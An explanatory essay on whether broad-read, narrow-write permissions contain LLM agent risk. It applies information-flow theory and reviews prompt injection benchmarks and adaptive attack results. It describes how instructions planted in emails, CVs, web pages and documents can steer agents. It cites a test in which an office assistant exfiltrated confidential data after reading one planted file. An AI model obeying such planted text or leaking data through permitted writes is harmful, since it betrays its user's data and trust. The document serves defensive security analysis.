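# Do broad read permissions and narrow write permissions contain the risk from LLM agents?

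## Agents, tools and the broad-read, narrow-write scheme

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is an LLM run in a loop where it can call tools and see their results. A tool is a function that the surrounding software offers to the model, such as opening a file, searching a mailbox, posting a comment or paying an invoice. People use agents to repair software, answer customers and handle email, and much of that work involves reading a lot of material and then making a few changes.

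Several widely used products let an agent read almost anything its user can read, but write only through a short list of approved operations. This is the broad-read, narrow-write scheme ("the scheme"), and each operation on the list is a permitted write. The scheme is easy to understand and takes fairly little work to set up. It is harder to settle whether it contains the risk from an agent that makes mistakes or that an outsider has tricked, because the model that does the reading also determines the content of each permitted write.

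### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README. The software around the model sends it that request, along with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns a request to run the command that prints the README. The software runs the command, appends the output to everything it sent before, and sends it all back to the model. The model, now with the README in its input, returns the next tool call, perhaps an edit to the file. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

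The model's context is all the text available to it when it chooses its next step. In Codex, each new prompt within a task begins with an exact copy of the previous one, which lets the servers reuse earlier computation. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the same build-up in agents based on its model, Claude, where the standing instructions, tool definitions, conversation, and tool inputs and outputs all accumulate over a session.

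When an agent's context nears its maximum length, the software replaces the older parts with a summary. An agent can also keep its context short by handing a subtask to a second agent, which starts with a fresh conversation and returns only its final answer. In both cases, the text that was read can still influence the agent, because a model wrote the summary or the answer with that text in its context.

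The model produces step four from text that includes both the user's request and a web page the agent opened at step three. Codex gives each item in its initial prompt a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) to indicate how much weight the item should have. But a role is only guidance to the model, and nothing in the loop prevents a sentence in a file from affecting the next tool call. Usually it should, because an agent needs to use what it reads, such as a README, to do its task.

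The scheme also depends on the model never running anything itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model emits a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments, and other software carries out the operation and returns the result. Ordinary code can therefore check the request before the operation runs, without consulting the model. Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, a manual page for the coding agent Claude Code, states that the program enforces the permission rules, so instructions to the model can change what it tries to do but not what the program allows.

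### Read tools, write tools and real settings

The usual test for a read tool is whether it changes anything. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind a common standard for connecting tools to agents, lets a tool's maker mark it as read-only, which means only that the tool does not modify its environment. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* similarly separates data tools, which fetch information, from action tools, which update records or send messages. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a survey of 177,000 tools, sorts them into perception, reasoning and action, but the distinction that matters for permissions is between perception and action.

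Sorting tools by whether they modify anything overlooks open-world reads, which are reads whose requests reach parties outside the system. OpenAI's guide lists web search among the data tools, and a search changes nothing for the user, but it sends the query to an outside company. Fetching a web page likewise sends a request to whoever runs the site. Model Context Protocol has a separate label for tools that deal with outside parties, but a permission system that checks only whether a tool modifies anything will treat an open-world read as harmless. The labels are also only hints. Model Context Protocol warns that an untrusted supplier can declare a tool read-only and delete files with it anyway, so whoever sets up the scheme needs better evidence than the label.

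Products differ in how they limit writes. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude can search and read the email, calendars and documents that the user's Google account can open, but by default it asks for approval before it sends or forwards an email, or shares or trashes a file. In Claude Code's manual mode, file reads and searches need no approval, while file edits and shell commands do, except for a built-in set of commands that the program recognises as read-only. GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run agents on code repositories, give the agents read access by default and route their writes through named operations such as creating an issue or adding a comment.

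Anthropic's settings rely on a person to approve Claude's actions, but that person can opt out. In Auto mode, Claude's actions in a Google account can run without approval unless an automated check flags them or the organisation requires approval, and Anthropic says the check can miss risky actions. GitHub's setting uses a list of permitted write actions that someone fixed in advance. In read-only mode that list is empty, and about 17% of users turn this mode on, according to Model Context Protocol.

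### Why the scheme appeals

A read leaves files, accounts and records unchanged, so an agent that opens the wrong document can just open another. A write may delete a folder or pay the wrong supplier, and some writes cannot be undone. OpenAI advises developers to rate the risk of each tool by factors including whether it can write, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. Allowing reads without a confirmation prompt also gives the user fewer prompts to answer and lets the agent look around for what it needs. The agent often cannot know which of two hundred files matters until it has opened some of them.

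Reading a document is only partly reversible. It leaves the document unchanged, but if the contents then reach someone who should not have them, no one can undo the disclosure.

The scheme also has a respected precedent in the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The principle holds that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. It assumes that errors and break-ins will happen, and it limits the damage because a program can misuse only the privileges it has. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* applies the principle to agents. It advises developers to start an agent with no permissions and add only what each task requires, which limits what any one compromised or badly prompted call can do.

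Least privilege, however, applies to reading as well as writing. An agent summarising one contract does not need access to all of the legal department's files, and AWS counts granting broad access for convenience as a mistake. The principle therefore supports the scheme's narrow write permissions but not its broad read permissions.

Microsoft describes how write access tends to become too broad in practice. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because that is quick and the job looks read-only. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants it wider write access than anyone intended. Microsoft also warns about combined access. If an agent can reach a company's mail, documents, support tickets and source code, each connection may seem safe when reviewed alone, but the agent can piece together data from all four, a combination nobody approved. Microsoft recommends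 separate roles for reading and writing, each limited to particular data as well as particular operations.

### What the attacker controls

Whether permissions contain the risk depends on what the attacker can do, and recent papers on agent security largely agree on this. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), the attacker can tamper with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources and can observe the effects of certain tool calls. The attacker cannot see what passes between the software and the model, or alter the user's messages, the model or the tool descriptions. *Flowsh* (2026) makes the same assumptions and gives a simple example of an observable effect, in which a request to the attacker's web server reveals the address requested.

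None of this requires special access. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes a "web-level attacker" who can publish a web page, send an email or add an entry to a shared database that the agent may read, and almost anybody can send an email.

The papers differ on two details. *Ghost in the Agent* assumes that the attacker has no access to the agent's standing instructions, whereas *Flowsh* and *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* assume that the attacker knows them. The second assumption is safer for judging a defence, since a defence that works only while its configuration stays secret is fragile. *Flowsh* also treats the model as trusted, while *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) treats it as an untrusted planner working over text that an attacker may have written. These two positions are compatible, because a model that nobody has tampered with can still produce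 output that follows the wrong person's text.

The threat model is an attacker who writes some of what the agent reads and sees some of what it does, but controls neither the model nor the permission system. It excludes stolen passwords, dishonest tool makers and bugs in the permission software, which are real problems but have other remedies. It also excludes mistakes that involve no attacker. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* notes that even when all the data is trustworthy, models misread what users want and make needless tool calls, and the consequences can be just as bad.

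An attacker of this kind mainly uses prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content that the agent reads so that the model follows them. Many papers call this "indirect" prompt injection to distinguish it from a user typing hostile instructions directly. It works because the user's request and the attacker's text reach the model in the same context, and models cannot reliably tell whose instructions are whose. The attacker needs no password and breaks no access rule, because the agent already has permission to read the page or email. Broad read permissions therefore give the attacker more places to plant instructions.

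An attacker often wants exfiltration, the movement of data to someone who is not entitled to it. The data has to reach a sink, a place where an action takes effect or where others can see the data. Model Context Protocol uses the programmer Simon Willison's account of the conditions for such theft, which he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Broad read permissions readily supply the first two. The scheme therefore has to prevent theft by restricting outside communication, and it succeeds only if no permitted write, and no open-world read, sends data where the attacker can see it. Nobody can judge this by examining one tool at a time, because a tool that searches email is harmless or dangerous depending on which other tools the agent has in the same session.

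### Three tests of containment

"Contain" can mean several things, and a scheme may achieve one without achieving the others. The simplest is limiting damage to data and systems, meaning what the agent could delete, overwrite, spend or break. This depends directly on which writes are permitted. If no permitted write can delete a repository, and no read tool has hidden side effects, the agent cannot delete the repository, whatever it has read.

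Whether the scheme prevents leaks needs a separate test, because leaks depend on where information ends up. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as reading or writing, and confinement as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. A scheme made of permissions does not necessarily provide confinement. For example, an agent allowed to comment on a public web page could post a customer's home address there without damaging any system. The permission check would allow the comment because commenting is on the list of permitted operations. Checking what data the comment was made from requires something more, such as the labels that information-flow theory attaches to data.

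The scheme faces its hardest test when an attacker has taken over the model, meaning that the attacker's text determines which tools the model calls and with what arguments. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* assumes that injection works and examines whether the surrounding software then executes the compromised request. Rules in ordinary code still apply to a hijacked model, whereas a protection that relies on the model noticing something suspicious may fail when it is needed. The list of permitted writes is one of the rules in code, so an attacker who controls the model still cannot add to it. However, the attacker can use any write already on the list, choose its arguments, and include in them anything the agent has read.

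## What information-flow theory says about the scheme

Information-flow theory is the part of computer security that deals with where data may end up, rather than who may open it. It grew out of work for the US military in the 1970s. Military computers held documents at several levels of secrecy and ran programs that nobody had fully checked, so their designers had to consider what a program could do with a secret file it was allowed to read. Anyone who gives an agent broad read permissions faces the same problem.

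### Bell and LaPadula's rules for secrets

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, set out a mathematical model of a secure computer. Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, restates it in modern notation. Each user, or program acting for a user, has a clearance, and each file has a classification. Both come from one set of levels, such as unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret. The two basic kinds of access are observing a file, which takes information out of it, and altering a file, which puts information in.

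The first rule, the simple security property (usually shortened to "no read up"), lets a program read a file only if the program's clearance is at least as high as the file's classification. This rule alone does not protect secrets. A program with a high clearance could copy a secret file into an unclassified one, and anyone could then read the copy without breaking the rule.

The second rule, the *-property (pronounced "star-property"), closes that route. Its slogan is "no write down". In an early form that Rushby quotes, if a program can observe file m and alter file n, then

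classification(n) ≥ classification(m)

This has to hold for every such pair of files, so a program that can read even one top-secret file must not alter anything below top secret, however few files it can alter.

*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974), a later volume of the same work, gives the reasoning. A program that can read a secret file and write to an unclassified one might copy the secret into the unclassified file. That file's label would then be wrong, and the system could no longer control who sees the secret. The system must therefore prevent a program from having both kinds of access together, whether or not the program would misuse them.

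Bell also made the rules more flexible in two ways. First, a program can run at a current level below its clearance, which lets it alter less secret files but stops it from observing more secret ones. Second, Bell exempted trusted programs from the *-property, but only where someone has shown that the program will not mix information in the way the rule guards against. An LLM agent that reads outside text is a poor candidate for that exemption, because the text can determine what the agent writes.

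### Biba's rules for trust

Bell and LaPadula's rules protect secrets, but they do not stop bad data from reaching important records. Kenneth Biba's integrity model, from the same decade, reverses the rules to address this, using levels that measure how far people trust a program or a piece of data. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, summarise the model in two rules: a program may not read data below its own integrity level unless its level drops to match, and it may not write to anything above its level.

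The version in which the level drops is the low-water-mark policy. After each read,

new level = min(current level, level of the data just read)

If a program starts at level 3 and reads a level-1 file, it drops to level 1 and may then alter only level-1 files, even if it later reads higher-level data. Biba disliked this in practice because a program could lock itself out of files it needed by reading the wrong thing, and could recover only by starting afresh.

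Biba's strict policy instead keeps the program's level fixed and blocks it from reading less trusted data. That data can't contaminate the program, but the program loses access to a lot of information. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a similar approach in GitHub's Agentic Workflows, where a filter removes content below a chosen level of trust, such as comments from unknown accounts, before the agent sees it.

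A third policy of Biba's, the ring policy, is very close to the broad-read, narrow-write scheme. It keeps the program's level fixed, lets it read anything, and checks only whether it may alter a given file. This is much more convenient, but it does not prevent indirect damage, in which a program alters a file it is allowed to alter but does so because of bad data it has read. Under the ring policy the program has to check its own inputs, and somebody has to verify that it does so properly. In an agent, the model would have to check the inputs, and it cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from an attacker's.

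Narisetty and colleagues apply the low-water-mark policy to agents. When the model reads untrusted data, its integrity level drops and it can no longer authorise actions that require trust.

### Denning's lattice

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) generalises the ladder of levels. Every piece of data and every place that can hold data has a label, and an order on the labels defines which flows the policy permits. A → B means that data labelled A may flow into a place labelled B. The order is transitive, so if A → B and B → C, then A → C. Otherwise a program could get round a ban on flows from A to C by copying the data to B first.

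Two labels can differ without either ranking above the other. In Denning's example, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and each label is a set of those categories. Medical data may flow only to places whose label includes "medical". Neither medical nor financial data ranks higher, but a report that uses both may flow only to places whose label includes both.

The label of such a report is the join of its sources' labels, which Denning writes A ⊕ B. The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each source's. Denning shows why the label cannot be any looser. If a system let a program store a + b in some file but not a, the program could set b to zero and store a there anyway.

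*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* builds a lattice for agents from two scales, confidentiality and integrity. Secret data may not flow to public places, and untrusted data may not flow to places that require trusted data, but the reverse flows are allowed. Combining the scales gives four labels. Trusted public data may go anywhere, while untrusted secret data may go only to places that accept both secret and untrusted data. When data is combined, the result is labeled with the join, which takes the more restrictive value on each scale. Combining a trusted secret with an untrusted public web page therefore produces untrusted secret data.

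Confidentiality labels can also list the people who may read the data. The join of two such labels is the overlap of their lists. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read a contract, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a budget, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

### Explicit flows, implicit flows and noninterference

Data can reach an output in two ways. In an explicit flow, a program copies or transforms the data into the output, as when an agent pastes a salary into an email. In an implicit flow, the data affects which action the program takes, and the action gives the data away. Denning illustrates this with one line of code:

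if a = 0 then b := 0

If b starts at 1, anyone who sees b afterwards knows whether a was zero, even if a was not zero and the program never changed b.

Agents often make choices like this. Suppose a manager tells an agent to send a standard enquiry form to a recruitment firm if a colleague's confidential review is bad. The form contains nothing from the review, but the firm can infer from receiving it that the review was bad.

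The rules on reading and writing block both kinds of flow among the files they cover, because they limit which files a program can connect at all. However, Purdue University's *Non-interference and Non-deducibility* points out that Bell and LaPadula's model describes mechanisms for preventing illegal flows without defining what it means for a system to have none. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) supplied a definition, which they called noninterference, in *Security Policies and Security Models*. SRI, where the theory originated, explains that one part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can influence what the second later sees.

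One way to test for this is to take a record of every user's actions, delete those of the users who handle secrets, and run the system again. The other users should see the same outputs as before. The equivalent test for an agent is to replace the salary file with a different one and keep everything else the same, including any random choices the model makes. The agent fails if an outsider can observe any difference, such as a change in the wording, number or order of emails.

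### What an agent that reads everything may write

Denning also states the rule for a program as a whole. If a program can read from a₁ to aₘ and can write to b₁ to bₙ, and each symbol stands for the label of that source or destination, then security requires

a₁ ⊕ a₂ ⊕ … ⊕ aₘ → bⱼ for every destination bⱼ

In words, the join of everything the program can read must be allowed to flow to every place it can write.

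This rule is crude for an ordinary program. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, observe that it applies even when some outputs depend on only a few of the inputs. It is easy to enforce because it ignores how the program works. They propose a more precise method, in which a compiler examines the program's text to find which inputs can reach which outputs.

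An LLM has no program text of that kind to examine. It computes each output from its whole context, so *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* gives the output the join of the labels of everything in the context. Finer-grained methods exist for models too, but without one, this coarse rule is the safe default.

Suppose an agent has permission to read everything its user can read, and does so. Its context then includes outside emails and web pages, which make the join untrusted, and confidential files, which make it secret. The agent may write only to sinks that accept untrusted data and whose readers are all allowed to see the secrets. The user's private notes might qualify, but a public comment, an email to a customer or a change to the company's accounts would not.

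This rule does not depend on the number of permitted writes. An agent with fifty ways to write to its user's private notes could satisfy it, while an agent whose only permitted write is posting a comment on a public page would break it. The scheme checks operations against a list without checking whether each sink may receive data from the agent's sources, as the theory requires. Shortening the list therefore helps only when it removes a sink that should not receive what the agent has read.

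A milder way to apply the rule is to compute the join only from what the agent has read so far. An agent with broad read permissions that has opened only one trusted, public file could still write almost anywhere. But the same write can be safe at the start of a session and unsafe ten minutes later, and a fixed list of write permissions cannot express that. An attacker may also influence the result by planting instructions that direct what the agent reads next.

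Denning found much the same gap in a real system. ADEPT-50 was a time-sharing system that kept a running label for each program, based on the files it had opened. But judging from its published description, a program with top-secret clearance could copy anything it had read into an existing unclassified file, because the system did not check the label when the program wrote. The permission scheme for LLM agents does not keep a running label.

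### An office assistant with three permitted writes

A payroll manager's LLM assistant might be allowed to read the manager's email and files but write in only three ways: saving a private draft, replying to an email, and changing an entry in the payroll system. The manager asks it to deal with the morning's messages. The assistant opens an email from someone outside the company and then the salary file.

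The email is untrusted, since anyone could have written it. It counts as public here, because the only outsider involved is its author. The salary file is trusted and secret. The join is

(untrusted, public) ⊕ (trusted, secret) = (untrusted, secret)

Each sink also has a label that limits what data it accepts. The private draft accepts untrusted and secret data, because only the manager sees it and it triggers no automatic action. The reply goes to an outsider, so it accepts only public data, which may be untrusted. The payroll system accepts secret data, because only payroll staff can see it, but the data must be trusted, because it determines what the company pays people.

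After both reads, information-flow rules would allow the draft. They would block the reply on confidentiality grounds because it could reveal salaries to the sender, and the payroll change on integrity grounds because the sender may have dictated it. The scheme would allow all three because they are on its list of permitted writes.

The verdicts depend on what the assistant has read:

| What the assistant has read | Label of its context | Private draft | Reply to the sender | Payroll change |
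|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside email only | untrusted, public | allowed | allowed | refused |
| Salary file only | trusted, secret | allowed | refused | allowed |
| Both | untrusted, secret | allowed | refused | refused |

No fixed list of permitted operations is right for all three rows. A list strict enough for the last row would allow only the private draft, so the assistant could not answer a simple enquiry or make a correction that the manager had asked for.

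The results in the table also depend on how people label the sinks. A company might decide that any outgoing email represents the company and so must be based only on trusted data. The reply in the first row would then also fail. The theory gives consistent results for a given set of labels, but it can't establish whether those labels are the right ones.

### Declassification, endorsement and label creep

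Sometimes the user wants a refused write to go through. For example, a former employee may write in to ask for a record of their final salary, and the manager can approve sending that one figure to that person. This deliberate release of secret data is called declassification. Endorsement is the equivalent decision to trust data. If an employee emails new bank details, the manager can confirm them by phone and mark them as trusted, which lets the payroll change go ahead.

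If the assistant decides to release a salary after reading an outsider's email, the outsider may have controlled that decision. Robust declassification rules this out by requiring that attackers cannot influence what the system releases. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes such a policy, which lets the agent take consequential actions only while its context is trusted. If the agent then releases a secret, the paper treats the release as intentional because no untrusted text could have prompted it, though the agent may still have made a mistake.

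Endorsement can be very quick. In GitHub's system, a project's maintainer can raise an outsider's comment to the "approved" level with a label or even an emoji reaction. GitHub Next acknowledges that the protection depends on the maintainers' judgement and the security of their accounts. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, everything posted from it counts as approved.

People need these exceptions because of label creep. A join never makes a label less restrictive, so an agent's label can only tighten as it reads, unless an exception loosens it. Carla's agent, for example, has read the contract and the budget and may now write only for Ben and Carla. If it then opens a performance review that only Ana and Carla may see, it may write only for Carla, so three ordinary documents are enough to stop it from writing to any of her colleagues.

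Broad read permissions speed this up, because an agent may open many files in search of the one it needs. Summarising the context does not help, since the summary has to carry the same label. Starting again with an empty context helps, as Biba found with low-water-mark programs, but the agent loses what it had learned.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* warns that frequent requests to approve exceptions wear people out. A manager who has approved thirty harmless releases may not look closely at the next. Approvals are more reliable when the agent needs fewer exceptions, which is a practical argument for limiting what it reads.

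### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Most people who connect tools to an agent have no labels. They can still count the agent's capabilities, and two popular rules rely on that count.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) advised users never to combine private data, untrusted content and outside communication. In information-flow terms, these are a secret source, an untrusted source and a public sink. His advice was for people who mix tools from different suppliers and cannot redesign the agent.

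This is good advice, and anyone can apply it before the agent runs, but it deals only with theft. If the office assistant could not reply or reach outsiders in any other way, the trifecta would be broken, but an outsider's email could still cause a payroll change. The advice also does not cover honest mistakes, such as an agent with no untrusted input sending a salary to the wrong customer. And because it treats "private" and "external" as yes-or-no questions, it gives little guidance on a salary posted in a chat that the whole company can read. The flow rule handles all these cases because it compares labels at each write.

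Counting capabilities can also forbid more than necessary. An agent that has all three but has read only the outside email, as in the first row of the table, can reply without exposing any salary. It is also easy to miss a capability. Willison points out that loading an image, or offering the user a link to click, can be enough to send data out.

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in 2025, lets an unsupervised agent have at most two of three properties in a session. The properties are processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. An agent with all three requires human supervision or some other reliable check. The rule improves on Willison's trifecta because its third property includes changes as well as messages. The office assistant would therefore need supervision even if it couldn't reply to messages.

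But two properties can be enough to break the flow rule. An agent that reads comments from strangers and edits a public website has no private data, yet a stranger could use it to change the site's content, so untrusted data would reach a sink that should require trust. An agent that reads salaries and sends email has no untrusted input, but it can still send the salaries to the wrong people. Only the remaining pair, untrusted input and private data, leaves the agent with no sink that could do harm, provided that its answers go only to the user and none of its read requests reach outsiders.

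Both rules are useful warnings about which agents need closer attention, but neither can decide whether a particular write is safe.

### Whether strict noninterference leaves any useful work

A serious objection is that strict noninterference would make agents nearly useless. Suppose a user asks an agent to suggest a meeting time to an outside client. A sensible suggestion depends on the user's private calendar. Noninterference requires the client to see the same thing whatever the calendar contains, so the agent cannot use the calendar to choose a time. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* concludes that enforcing noninterference would more or less mean banning writes to public places after any read of secret data.

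Labels also block harmless writes. After opening the salary file, the office assistant might try to reply only "Thank you, we have received your message". That reply reveals no salary, but the rule blocks it because the assistant's context contains salaries.

Better engineering can reduce these false alarms but cannot remove them all. Denning and Denning show that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether some run of it would leak. A method that never misses a leak must therefore reject some safe programs. For example, their checker rejects a program that copies a secret only if x is both zero and not zero, because the forbidden copy appears in the program's text even though it can never happen.

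Designers usually respond by enforcing a weaker property. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* uses explicit secrecy, which restricts explicit flows but allows implicit ones. The paper notes that web browsers and TaintDroid, which tracks private data on Android phones, made the same compromise. An agent can still act in public after the system has handled secret data, if the software can establish that the content of the action did not come from that data. The suggested meeting time does come from the calendar, so somebody would still have to declassify it.

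The compromise is reasonable for most office work, where the main danger is that an agent copies out a document or a list of customers. But an observer who sees which actions the agent takes may still learn something. A choice between two actions reveals at most one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. That is very little of a salary file, but it is enough to reveal whether the company plans to dismiss someone.

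## How hostile instructions arrive through reading

The office assistant's context became untrusted as soon as it opened one email from outside the company. An agent with broad read permissions has many more ways to read text that an attacker may have written.

### Who can write what the agent reads

Narisetty and colleagues treat everything in an agent's context as untrusted except its standing instructions and the user's own messages. The main channels differ in who can write to them:

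| What the agent reads | Who can put text there |
|---|---|
| Web pages | anyone who runs a site, or can post a comment on one |
| Issues in a public code repository | anyone with an account on the hosting service |
| Email | anyone who knows the address |
| Documents and local files | everyone with edit access, and the authors of any files the user downloaded |
| Tool descriptions | whoever supplies the tool |
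| Stored memory | whoever wrote the text that an earlier session saved |

Tool descriptions and memory are easy to overlook because the agent doesn't seek them out. The software adds tool descriptions to the context before the agent reads anything else. Text saved in memory carries over from one session to later ones, so an attacker's sentence can return long after the agent has left the page it came from.

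Local files can carry hostile instructions even when the user chose the folder. VentureBeat describes a test of Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, by the security firm PromptArmor. PromptArmor planted one document in a folder of confidential data, and the assistant sent private data out through an address that its sandbox allowed. The attack worked on both Claude Haiku and Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time.

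Each read permission adds the authors of that source to the people who may have written part of the context:

possible authors = authors of source 1 ∪ authors of source 2 ∪ … ∪ authors of source n

Suppose a coding agent may read only a project's source code, all of it written by three maintainers. Only those three people can then put text in front of the model. If the agent may also read the project's public issues, anyone with an account can do so. Permission to fetch web pages extends this to anyone with a website. The number of possible attackers grows most when the agent gains its first source that is open to strangers. Later sources add fewer new people, but they give the same attacker more places to try. A filter like GitHub's, which hides strangers' comments from the agent, reduces this exposure, but the agent then also misses strangers' bug reports.

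Even the user's message may contain someone else's text. Narisetty and colleagues repeat Willison's warning that an attacker can trick a user into pasting in text, and the software will then give that text the user's authority.

### Why the SQL comparison only goes so far

A recruiter might ask an LLM to score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate can hide an instruction to the model inside a CV, as David C points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The recruiter meant the CV as data, but the model may follow the instruction.

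Security specialists know this pattern from SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written website builds a query by joining its own SQL to whatever a visitor typed into a form, so a visitor who types SQL may be able to read or change the entire database. Prompt injection is similar to the extent that a developer also mixes instructions with a stranger's text and hands the mixture to a system that acts on it.

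Narisetty and colleagues group both attacks with several older ones, and conclude from those that engineers have fixed that separating instructions from data solved the problem, while trying to recognise malicious input did not. For SQL, the separation comes from parameterised queries. The program gives the database a query with a gap in it, and the database works out what the query does before the visitor's text fills the gap. The database then treats that text as a value, whatever it contains.

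This works because SQL has a grammar, which the database uses to tell commands from values. A model has no such step and receives the whole context as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), from which it predicts what comes next. Marking some passages as data can guide the model, as Codex's roles do, but doesn't enforce the separation. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues, who found that current models did not keep instructions and data usefully apart, and that neither prompting nor further training reliably fixed this.

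Unlike a database, which never needs to obey what a visitor types into a form, an agent often needs to follow what it reads, such as the installation steps in a README. Whether a sentence in a file counts as an instruction therefore depends partly on the user's request, and even a perfect record of where each sentence came from would not be enough to decide.

David C prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, a privileged program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" and advises designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. The article also quotes a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, much as in Biba's low-water-mark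 policy.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

Without a guaranteed boundary, researchers have to measure how often models follow the wrong text. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, simulates an office workspace, a team chat, a bank and a travel agency. Its first published version has 97 user tasks, which are ordinary requests, and 27 injection tasks, which are goals an attacker might have, such as a payment to the attacker's account.

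Each test pairs a user task with an injection task from the same environment, which gives 629 tests. The test software plants the attacker's instructions in something the agent will read while working on the user's request, such as an email or a transaction record. After the agent finishes, ordinary code checks whether it completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. The attack success rate is the share of tests in which the agent achieved the attacker's goal. Checking the user's task matters too, because an agent that refused every request would have a perfect security score but be useless.

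AgentDojo's standard attacks are fixed and were written before the defences they are used to test, but a real attacker can study a defence before attacking. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defence works and revises the attack until it succeeds or the attempts run out.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested twelve published defences against adaptive attacks. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Human attackers reached a 100% success rate. The broken defences included methods that mark untrusted text, separate detectors that look for injections, and models trained to resist them.

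Jia and colleagues found the same weakness in a detector called Attention Tracker. It separated attacks from harmless text perfectly on standard benchmarks, but it missed 69% of another set of attacks, and it missed all of them once the researchers had adapted the attack to it.

### What repeated attempts do

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests by the security company Gray Swan in which attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

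If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.047)ᵏ

This comes to about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured figures are lower, so the attempts were not independent, probably because some test cases are much harder to break than others. If attacks never work in 37% of cases and have a 7.5% chance per attempt in the other 63%, the average success rate for one attempt is 4.7%. Applying the same formula to only the breakable cases gives an overall rate of 34% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred. These rates are very close to what Gray Swan measured, although other mixtures of cases would fit too. On this reading, a hundred attempts were enough to break nearly every breakable case.

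Newer models do far better on the same kind of test. In September 2026, Anthropic published figures for Claude Fable 5.1 in a system card, a developer's report on how it tested a model. Attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. Gray Swan ran this test with 1,804 attacks from public competitions that had each worked on several models. The test has changed since Opus 4.5, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. But the attacks are strong. With fifteen attempts, they succeeded 24% to 53% of the time against most other developers' leading models, and 9.2% of the time against the best of those, Gemini 3.7 Flash.

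At such low rates, the chance of a successful attack rises with repeated attempts almost as it would if the attempts were independent. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 5 of 7,124 runs, or about 0.07%, which the formula converts to about 0.7% for ten attempts and 1% for fifteen. The fifteen-attempt rate was 4.1% when the model operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% in coding, and zero when it called tools directly, as most agents under the scheme do.

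### The same models against a stronger attacker

Those 1,804 attacks were fixed in advance. Anthropic also reports adaptive tests, in which Gray Swan trained an automated attacker, Shade, on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. The results below are for models with extended reasoning turned on. The probes in the last two columns are a separate safeguard that checks what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

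| Model | Earlier attacker: successful attempts | Stronger attacker: successful attempts | Stronger attacker, with probes: successful attempts | Stronger attacker, with probes: scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

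The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% on the same 40 scenarios because the attacker, Shade, improved. Opus 5 looked safer than either Fable model against the earlier version of Shade but was the weakest of the four models against the stronger one. An attack success rate therefore depends on both the model and the attacker, and a low rate may only mean that the model hasn't yet faced a strong enough attacker.

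When one of Anthropic's classifiers blocks a request to Fable 5.1 as a possible cyberattack, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. This happened to about 64% of requests in the stronger test. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That is encouraging, but the requests the classifier didn't divert may have been easier to resist, and it makes little difference to the user which model the attacker fooled.

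Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test and does not expect real attackers to do as well. Shade trained on the same scenarios that Gray Swan then used to test the models. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that they are more likely to be noticed if they try repeatedly.

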